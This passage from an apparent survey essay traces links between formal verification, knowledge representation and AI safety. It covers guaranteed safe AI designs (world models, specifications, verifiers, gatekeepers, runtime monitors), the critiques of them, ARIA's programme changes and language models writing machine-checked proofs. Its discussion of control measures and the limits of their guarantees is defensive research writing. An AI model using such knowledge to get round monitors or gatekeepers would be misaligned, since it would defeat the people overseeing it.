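Bibliometric studies, which analyse large collections of publications statistically, can cover tens of thousands of people, whereas workshop programmes list a few hundred at most. They can also show how separate two research communities are. Two such studies describe divisions that resemble the one between the logic-based fields and machine learning safety, although neither measures that division directly.

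### Symbolic and connectionist AI

In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) studied the rivalry between symbolic AI, in which computers manipulate explicit statements, and connectionist AI, which uses neural networks. Knowledge representation belongs to the symbolic side. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for terms typical of each approach. They found 65,522 symbolic publications using terms such as "knowledge representation", "expert system" and "theorem prover", and 106,278 connectionist ones using terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". They compared how many works the two collections cited from 1935 to 2005, adjusting for the size of the database.

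Connectionist work was ahead of symbolic work in the early years, when it was part of cybernetics, the study of machines that correct themselves through feedback. Symbolic work overtook it in the 1960s and stayed ahead until the early 1990s. By the mid-1990s, long before deep learning became famous, connectionist work was clearly ahead again.

Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications on AI, linking authors who often appear in the same reference lists. The map split into two clusters, one around Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton and the other around John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers famous for attacking symbolic AI, were in McCarthy's cluster, so authors can be close on such a map even when they disagree.

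Weld and Etzioni published their call to arms in 1994, just as symbolic AI was losing its lead. Researchers who trained in the following decades had less reason to read about classical planners, which may be part of why most later papers on side effects overlooked their paper. In earlier decades, symbolic researchers had excluded neural network researchers. Between 1964 and 1974, symbolic AI groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of US Air Force and ARPA (now DARPA) grant money for AI research. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a simplified, one-layer network could not compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, after which neural network researchers lost their funding.

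McCarthy later said he had invented the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid association with cybernetics and Norbert Wiener. Histories of alignment now include Wiener's 1960 warning about the purposes people put into machines.

The study does not cover safety research, and its search terms leave out "model checking" and "formal verification". It is good evidence that knowledge representation lost influence, but it provides little evidence about formal methods, which had a separate history in industry.

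### Safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different divide, between AI safety, which includes topics such as deception and loss of control, and AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search and a language model check to narrow these to 6,442 relevant papers. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to its keywords, labelled authors according to their papers, and linked co-authors. They preferred co-authorship to citations because people cite for many reasons, whereas writing a paper together is direct evidence of collaboration.

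By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same type. Chains of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned those labels at random.

The divide looks real, but some of Roytburg and Miller's other numbers make it less dramatic. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of these counted as mixed. Chains of five collaborations connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. The figure was still 52.9% when labels were assigned at random, so it mostly reflects a few people writing many papers with many others.

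The results cannot show how far apart formal methods researchers and alignment researchers are. The safety keywords include "formal verification" and "mathematical guarantees", so a paper on verifying an aircraft controller counts as safety, as does a paper on deceptive chatbots. The main conferences on verification and knowledge representation are not among the 12. A study of this gap would have to add those conferences and label the fields separately. It would also need citation data, because people can learn from a paper without working with its author.

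### What the agendas say about neighbouring fields

Research agendas are a more direct source, because writing one means deciding which other work matters. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2021) are written from a formal methods perspective. The Dagstuhl manifesto by Delgrande and colleagues is an agenda for knowledge representation. For safety, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports how researchers rated areas from a list of 105.

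| Source | On formal methods | On knowledge representation | On machine learning safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshia and colleagues | Main subject | Suggest using logic to explain what a learned system does | Discuss adversarial examples and models of human behaviour |
| Wing | Main subject | Does not discuss it | Discusses robustness, fairness and privacy, but not alignment |
| Delgrande and colleagues | Report that research on reasoning about actions is converging with model checking | Main subject | Give one sentence to verifying learned models, and brief passages to norms and safer robots |
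| O'Brien and colleagues | Include it as one area, which came 54th of the 76 ranked | Name no area after it | Main subject |

Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper for a 2016 workshop on the safety and control of AI, the same summer that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. They argue that machine learning makes it hard to model a system and its environment and to state the property to prove. In rush-hour traffic, for example, nobody can list everything that matters, and if the model lets other drivers do anything, the verifier will report so many unrealistic accidents that its results are useless. The system is also hard to model because it may change as it learns, and the property is hard to state when it involves pedestrians, because nobody has a formal definition of one.

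Seshia and colleagues avoided having to define what a pedestrian looks like by specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of its vision system. For example, "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalise. Russell and colleagues had hoped to combine guarantees about an agent's components into a guarantee for the whole agent. Seshia and colleagues pointed out that engineers had theories for doing this with circuits but not with learned components, so they started with the whole system.

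They proposed that the verifier find assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the property, and that the car monitor those assumptions as it drives. For example, a proof might assume that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than a certain limit. If the sensors detect harder braking, the car can detect that the proof no longer applies and give the driver an explanation. The assumptions should be as weak as possible, but making them easy to monitor and understand may require stronger ones. The method had worked only in simple cases.

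Some of these ideas resemble alignment research. Seshia and colleagues recommend specification mining, which infers a likely specification from examples of behaviour, much as alignment researchers infer a reward function from human choices. They also discuss inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward a person seems to be pursuing. They use it to predict human drivers, whereas alignment researchers use such methods to find out what a machine's goal should be.

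Wing, who had run the US National Science Foundation's computer science directorate, wanted to bring together researchers in formal methods, trustworthy computing and AI. A traditional verification task has the form

E, M ⊨ P,

meaning that the system M has the property P in the environment E. For a learned model, Wing proposed

D, M ⊨ P,

where D describes the data, both the data available for training and testing and the data the model will meet in use. A company may train a recruiting tool on one group of applicants, for example, and want it to be fair to future groups. A proof must say which groups those are. It cannot cover every possible distribution of data, because no model works on all of them, so someone has to describe the distributions that are similar enough to count.

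That description may rest on the same assumptions as the model, in which case the proof will share the model's mistakes. Wing suggests checking the description with separate statistical methods, or starting with one simple enough for a person to inspect. The right property to prove also depends on the task. A dent in the door should not change the output of a network that recognises cars on the road, but it should change the output of one that inspects new cars in a factory.

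Wing's list of desirable properties includes fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency, several of which Roytburg and Miller count as ethics topics. The property closest to alignment is reliability, which Wing explains with the question "Does the system do the right thing?" The article's 60 references do not include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published five years earlier. Wing was clearly interested in harm from learned systems, but approached it through trustworthy computing, a field with its own problems and funding programmes. Wing also warns that some properties, such as transparency, may be impossible to formalise, and that verification will cover only what people can formalise.

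### Knowledge representation and safety in each other's priorities

The manifesto by Delgrande and colleagues does not include safety among its four major challenges for knowledge representation, which are common sense, acquiring and maintaining knowledge, combining symbolic and learned systems, and explainable AI. It has one sentence on verifying machine learning models, with robustness to adversarial attacks as an example. It also cites reward machines and restraining bolts, but mainly as ways of combining symbolic reasoning with reinforcement learning.

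Explainability is the challenge most obviously connected to safety. They acknowledge that a symbolic system that imitates a neural network can explain the network's decisions only if the imitation is accurate, but if it is accurate enough, users could replace the network with it. Purely symbolic systems are not easy to explain either, since a correct proof may be far too long for a non-specialist to follow.

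O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take part in their survey, and 53 did, between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the categories that matched their own expertise and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5. An area's importance was the extent to which solving its main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Its tractability was the extent to which an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a score for how promising the area is:

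| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 4 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.8 | 54 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |

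The 11 people who rated formal verification had all chosen theoretical foundations and provable safety as one of their fields, so hostility from outsiders cannot explain its low rank. They thought it fairly important but were, on average, close to neutral on whether $10 million would achieve much. Opinions differed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area. With so few ratings, one changed answer can move an area several places, so the table is a rough guide at best. The question also puts long-term research at a disadvantage. Anything that makes proofs easier to produce could raise the tractability scores.

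Shields would probably fall under safe reinforcement learning for systems other than language models, an area that received too few ratings to be ranked. Formal verification is itself on the list, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a version of the paper by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry as an example of it. Several areas, including explainability and the choice of values for AI systems, cover some of the same subjects as knowledge representation, but the list does not present knowledge representation as a source of methods.

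### Belief revision and the editing of language models

Belief revision shows how slowly an idea can spread between these fields. It is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when new information may contradict them. The dominant approach is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Belief revision began in philosophy, but knowledge representation researchers now do most of the work on it.

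AGM consists of postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. Let K be a set of beliefs that already includes everything that follows from it. Let K + φ be the result of adding the statement φ to K and drawing all the consequences, even if they are contradictory. Let K * φ be the agent's beliefs after a proper revision. The postulates include:

- **Success.** K * φ contains φ.
- **Inclusion.** K * φ contains nothing that is not in K + φ.
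- **Vacuity.** If K does not contain ¬φ, then K * φ contains everything in K + φ.
- **Consistency.** K * φ is consistent unless φ contradicts itself.

Suppose an agent believes that a company has its head office in Paris and that Paris is in France. It then learns that the head office is not in France. The success postulate requires the agent to accept this, and the consistency postulate requires it to give up one of the old beliefs. The postulates do not determine which one, so the agent also needs an ordering of its beliefs by how firmly it holds them, known as epistemic entrenchment. If it is more certain that Paris is in France, it will conclude that the head office is not in Paris.

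Ranking possible worlds by plausibility also gives the same kind of result. After learning φ, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where φ holds. A representation theorem shows that such constructions can produce the revisions that satisfy the postulates. The original theory covered only a single revision and did not specify how the ranking should change. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl later extended it to a series of revisions.

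Developers of language models have a similar problem with model editing, which means correcting a fact in a trained model without retraining it. If the company moves its head office from Paris to Rome, a good edit should also change the model's answer about which country the office is in, but not its answer about the capital of France. In 2024, 39 years after the AGM paper, Peter Hase and co-authors connected model editing with belief revision.

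Delgrande and colleagues give reasons why a machine learning researcher might not have looked to belief revision sooner. Research on the subject has been almost entirely theoretical, with no standard test problems and few compelling examples, and the few prototypes usually scale badly. The AGM framework is also so dominant that specialists sometimes regard a method that violates one of its postulates as not really about belief change. Delgrande and colleagues call for practical applications, but their section on belief revision does not mention language models.

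The theory also fits language models imperfectly. AGM assumes that an agent has a definite set of beliefs and has drawn every conclusion from them. A language model has no such set, and it may give contradictory answers to two versions of the same question. The postulates are therefore more useful for testing edits than for making them. Under the success postulate, the model should give the new answer however the user phrases the question, and under the consistency postulate, its other answers should not conflict with the new one. Someone still has to decide which related answers should change, which is the problem of entrenchment again. The work on series of revisions is also relevant because developers may need to make thousands of edits to the same model.

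Targeted changes to language models matter for safety because developers may want to remove dangerous knowledge as well as correct mistakes. Such changes ranked 67th of 76 in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, with average ratings of 3 for both importance and tractability.

### Possible reasons for the distance

Delgrande and colleagues describe "unfortunate barriers" between knowledge representation and machine learning, such as different terminology and different expectations about how much theory and experiment a paper should contain. The main knowledge representation conference has generally allowed 9 or 10 pages, compared with 5 or 6 at larger AI conferences, and expects more mature work, so it is a poor place to publish recent results in a fast-moving field. But publishing habits cannot explain the oldest case, in which Weld and Etzioni presented their paper at a general AI conference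 and Amodei and colleagues cited it without using its constraints.

Careers explain why researchers stayed away from machine learning better in knowledge representation than in formal methods. Delgrande and colleagues report that the success of machine learning has left knowledge representation with fewer academic jobs and fewer students. The field's main textbook was nearly 20 years old when they wrote. A shrinking field has fewer people to work on a new subject and fewer graduates who might take its ideas elsewhere. Formal methods, by contrast, was doing well. Wing describes a surge of interest in verifying critical software and lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies using such methods. Verification researchers may have stayed away because they had plenty of other work.

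The two sides also disagreed about what counts as progress. Cardon and colleagues interviewed a researcher who described the 2012 meeting where a neural network won an image recognition contest by about ten percentage points. The losers were not logicians, but they believed that researchers should be able to explain every step of a method, and they felt that about ten years of careful work had been thrown away. People who prove theorems about their systems had even more reason to distrust a result that nobody could explain.

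Shared tests seem to have mattered a lot. Verification and machine learning researchers began to cite each other once they had local robustness, a property that both could measure on the same networks. Gridworlds played a similar role for side effects, which both machine learning researchers and planners went on to study. Belief revision and most work on deontic logic had no such tests. The causation could partly run the other way, since people also build shared tests because they already want to work together. But adversarial examples attracted verification researchers before there was any competition or common file format, so in that case the measurable problem came first.

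Size is a good reason not to attempt a proof about a whole language model. In the 2017 revision of their paper, Seshia and colleagues described modeling a network with "thousands of parameters" as challenging, and the largest models now have about a trillion. But size does not explain the neglect of shields, normative supervisors and tests based on the AGM postulates, because none of these requires examining the agent's weights.

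Researchers in all three fields acknowledge that specification is difficult. Seshia and colleagues avoided the problem by specifying the whole system instead of the component, which works for a car because a safe distance is easy to define. It does not work for a chatbot, because nobody can specify its overall behaviour. This fits the pattern of contact between the fields, which has been closest on robustness and the control of physical systems, where specifications are short, and weakest on the alignment of language models. Formal methods researchers mostly kept to systems they could specify, while alignment researchers turned to human feedback.

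## Guaranteed safe AI and its critics, 2023 to 2026

Starting in 2023, a group of well-known researchers argued that formal methods should extend beyond systems with short specifications. They wanted proofs that even an AI system more capable than any person would not cause harm.

### Proof-carrying code and provable contracts

Max Tegmark, who had co-written the research priorities of 2015, wrote *Provably safe systems* (2023) with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Its argument starts from the observation that no system, however intelligent, can do something provably impossible. The paper's basic tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula helped to develop in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one takes little computation, so the computer's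 owner does not have to trust whoever wrote the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend this to physical actions through "provable contracts", secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule. They considered a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Provable contracts would interrupt the plan at every stage. Chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

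"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposed that neural networks would discover useful algorithms and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs attached. People would still decide on the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro did not expect anyone to verify a large neural network itself. Writing such code and proofs took enormous effort in 2023, so the plan relied on AI learning to do it.

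### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader version of the idea, in which a guaranteed safe AI system has three components. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a quantified guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote mainly about outright proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of harm.

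If an AI system proposes a plan for running a power grid, for example, the verifier uses the world model to work out what the plan could lead to. The plan takes effect only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification, an arrangement known as a gatekeeper. During operation, a monitor compares events with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup system takes over if they differ. Like a shield, this design works regardless of how the AI inside was trained.

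The 17 authors came from fields that had seldom worked together. Christian Szegedy had led the first paper on adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett had helped to build Reluplex. Sanjit Seshia and Jeannette Wing had written agendas for verifying AI, Joseph Halpern is known for logics of knowledge and causation, and Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, Bengio, Tegmark, Stuart Russell and David "davidad" Dalrymple had discovered how similar their plans were. Few papers have brought these fields together so broadly, although agreeing on a position paper is easier than building a system together. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" traces its three-part design to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961.

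Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
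| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
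| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or higher. The levels can also vary within one system, which might use strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people around it.

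A safety specification, unlike many reward functions, must be one that a system can satisfy completely. An agent that maximises an unlimited score always has a reason to increase it, whereas an agent that only has to keep the risk of harm below a limit can stop once it has done so. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define, and that an easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm when a capable system optimises for it.

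People are also difficult to model, because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a very advanced AI and probably impossible to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest specifying a range of possible behaviours, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. Shielding models the environment in much the same way.

### How model error affects a guarantee

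Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 0.001 according to the world model. Let P be the model's distribution over outcomes and Q the real one. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

If this distance is at most 0.01 and H is the event that harm occurs, then

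Q(H) ≤ P(H) + TV(P, Q) ≤ 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011.

The bound that holds in reality is 0.011, which is 11 times the bound in the proof. Nearly all of it comes from the model's error, so a better verifier would hardly help. Proving that harm is impossible in the model would lower the real bound only to 0.01, whereas making the model ten times as accurate would lower it to 0.002. It is also hard to show that the distance between the model and reality is as small as 0.01, because data are scarcest for rare events, which include most disasters.

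Errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a plan is provably safe for n steps in the model, it will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.0001, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000.

The verifier can account for model error by proving a bound for every distribution in a given set. If the set contains every distribution within 0.01 of P, the proven bound will be 0.011. That bound holds in reality as long as the true distribution is in the set, which someone has to establish from evidence about the world.

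### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024, Andrew Dickson critiqued both papers in detail in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Omohundro answered in the discussion that followed. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, published a long reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, in 2025.

Dickson's main objection was that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers had used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

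Ammann agreed that the guarantees are about a model, but argued that the model only has to be sound. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Omohundro pointed out that engineers design bridges using equations, tables of material properties and safety rules, and that these bridges often stand for a very long time. However, those rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still fails, and the original proposal was meant to defend against that kind of adversary.

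Ammann's answer is correct in principle, and it works for shields and aircraft controllers. But a model loose enough to be sound may be too loose to prove anything useful. Seshia and colleagues had already described this problem in traffic, where a car cannot be safe if other drivers may do anything. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, whom the group had invited to co-author the 2024 paper, commented under Ammann's reply that it was "risible" to claim that useful sound models of this kind were feasible. He also thought runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That criticism is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits reality.

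Dickson expected guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann replied that short guarantees can be enough if a backup controller is available. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety a couple of steps ahead. This makes each proof much easier, but the risk of a model error still builds up over thousands of steps unless the monitor catches the errors in time.

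Even a perfect model needs data on the initial state of the world. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and Dickson concluded that complete data on a whole person would not be available soon. Ammann replied that only exact predictions require complete data, and that a range of possible starting values is often enough. This works well for a water tank, where a safety margin can cover errors in the gauge, but poorly for systems in which small differences grow quickly. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for well-understood fields in which chaotic behaviour does not dominate.

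Dickson's most detailed example was a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argued that researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to predict how a new virus would affect someone. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro said that the aim was just to ensure that a synthesiser makes only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. This restriction requires no model of the human body, and Dickson's argument does not apply to it. But Omohundro's reply does not defend the stronger claims in the two papers he co-wrote. Tegmark and Omohundro described AI that would produce only biochemical designs "provably safe for humans", and Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an agent that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence is below a set limit.

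Ammann defended a version of the stronger claim. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could model each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect the cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious rule. It would miss other routes to harm, such as toxins that kill cells by punching holes in the membrane from outside, or DNA that someone deliberately inserts into human cells, which Dickson had mentioned. Ammann described the idea as an illustration and said it was beyond current capabilities.

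Dickson asked how anyone could prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, and the developer cannot know who will see an answer or what they will do with it. Ammann largely conceded the point, saying that language is too open for a formal definition of safety and that the approach does not suit chatbots. Engineers can list the states that an electrical grid or a supply chain should avoid, which is much easier than describing everything people value.

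Even for software, how much a proof must model depends heavily on the property being proved. Proving that nobody can log in to a computer without a password requires a model of that computer, while proving that a program will never damage any other computer on the internet would require a model of all of them, including their undiscovered bugs.

A buyer who can check a proof may still be unable to tell whether it describes the machine being sold, which could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but the buyer would then have to trust the hardware. Ammann's 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, still lists matching the proof to the machine as a problem that needs further work.

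Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He accepted that it might become good at proofs, but expected it to be less useful for building models and specifications, at least until it was already dangerous. AI has since improved very quickly at proofs, but whether it can help with models and specifications before it becomes dangerous remains open.

The replies defend a narrower proposal than the one Dickson attacked. Locks on dangerous equipment, verified software and controllers for well-understood physical systems are reasonable aims. But the claim that proofs are the only way to control superhuman AI fails, because such an AI would also act through people and other systems that nobody can model. Hatfield-Dodds similarly complained that the proposal's advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about powerful general AI when they discuss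 importance. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought that was unfair because less than a year had passed since the 2024 paper and several projects had only just received funding.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Much of that funding came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the original thesis in early 2024, and work began in the middle of that year. The plan was to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with mathematical guarantees, and to show that these systems were valuable in practice. Dalrymple hoped this would help create an international consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

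| Original technical area | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Create languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | ARIA expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
| Machine learning | Give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use these tools | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Applications | Build gatekeepers for uses such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | First projects continued, but ARIA dropped the next round and turned to cybersecurity |

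The theory projects ARIA funded include work on probabilistic logic at Tallinn University of Technology, on the semantics of safeguarded AI at the University of Manchester and on types for probabilistic programs at the University of Kent. These subjects belong to logic and programming language theory. Most of the machine learning expertise would have come from the second technical area. ARIA had planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months each to write full proposals, then choose one organisation for the main award.

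ARIA never chose a winner for the £18 million. On November 28, 2025, its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would no longer invest in specialised AI. Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, that measurements by the evaluator METR showed the same trend, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to produce would soon arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told ARIA's chief technology officer that the selection would probably end without a winner. The officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

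ARIA later redirected the applications area too. Its original purpose was to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed developers might keep the most dangerous AI out of public hands, an assumption ARIA said events had proved false. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that run behind it, so it does little against a powerful model that anyone can use without one. Strengthening the software that attackers would target helps whether or not developers adopt gatekeepers.

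Dalrymple then became the programme's technical advisor, and Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, took over as director. Ammann's second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), published in May, moves the £18 million to tooling and states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using large numbers of AI agents to build verified software, hardware and control systems.

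The proposed toolkit would store models, specifications and proofs in a shared database. An agent could add a theorem only with a valid proof, so other agents could rely on it without checking it again. For physical systems, the toolkit would also store certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. One type, the Lyapunov function, is a quantity that keeps falling until a system settles, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. A neural network can learn to propose such a function, and a small trusted program can check it. As AI takes over more of the proofs, mistakes in the specifications and assumptions matter more, so part of the money goes to software that helps people inspect both. Ammann acknowledges that the amount of useful work the agents can do will still depend on how reliable and well aligned they are.

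ARIA cancelled the machine learning work before it reached the main stage, so the programme never tested whether a dedicated team could train AI to build gatekeepers. The change of direction therefore does not show that guaranteed safe AI failed. The cancellation also removed the largest planned collaboration between machine learning and formal methods. Cybersecurity is a more modest goal but has better evidence behind it. HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, fitted real vehicles, including a helicopter, with formally verified components such as seL4, and these withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

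ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 20, 2026, invited applications from blue teams, which would build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a red team, which would try to break it. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* funding notice, each blue team could receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million and the red team £2 million to £3 million. The call closed on July 1, and ARIA's programme page does not yet name the winners. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that ARIA has since reopened blue-team applications on a rolling basis until October 31.

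ARIA has also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" theme to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Blue teams work in eight-week cycles and have to state which attacks their proofs cover. The red team can then look for attacks that those assumptions left out, which cannot be found from the proofs alone.

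## Language models as provers and formal checks on AI agents, 2024 to 2026

ARIA changed course partly because general-purpose AI was improving faster than the agency had expected. Formal proof was one of the areas where this progress mattered most. For years, verification researchers had dealt with machine learning mainly as a new kind of system to verify, but now they could also use it to write their proofs.

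### How proofs became cheap

Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Formalising the Feit-Thompson theorem, a result in algebra, took six years and about 150,000 lines. Few companies would put that much work into verifying a program they expected to change the following month.

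At first, language models reduced this work but did not remove the need for an expert. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". By September 2026, Claude needed much less help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard had started a project in 2024 to do the same and expected it to take years.

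Language models are well suited to writing proofs because mistakes in a proof do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI agent tries again. People have to trust only the checker, which is a small program, and not the model. Proof-carrying code relies on the same principle, but in the 1990s people still had to find the proofs.

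AI has also increased the demand for proofs. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points out that when agents write programs, engineers no longer fully understand the code and need some other reason to believe it works. Once writing code is very fast, most of the remaining gains will come from checking it.

### The proofs for 123 open-source libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on libraries that many other programs use. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on a huge number of generated inputs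 to see whether any makes it fail. It can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, however long it runs.

A fuzz test already contains a simple specification, which is that the program should not crash. The team used this to avoid writing specifications from scratch:

1. They turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a formal property of the compiled program.
2. Claude wrote a proof of that property for the proof assistant Rocq.
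3. Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepted or rejected it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs that a program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library, and took a few weeks.

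The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. But the property they prove is much weaker than the one proved for seL4, because a library can satisfy it and still produce wrong output. For example, an image decoder would satisfy it even if it returned a black square for every file.

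Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logical errors and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. One overflow was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude prepared fixes for the bugs. In a more demanding test, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard. This proof of correct behaviour was possible because engineers had already written the standard.

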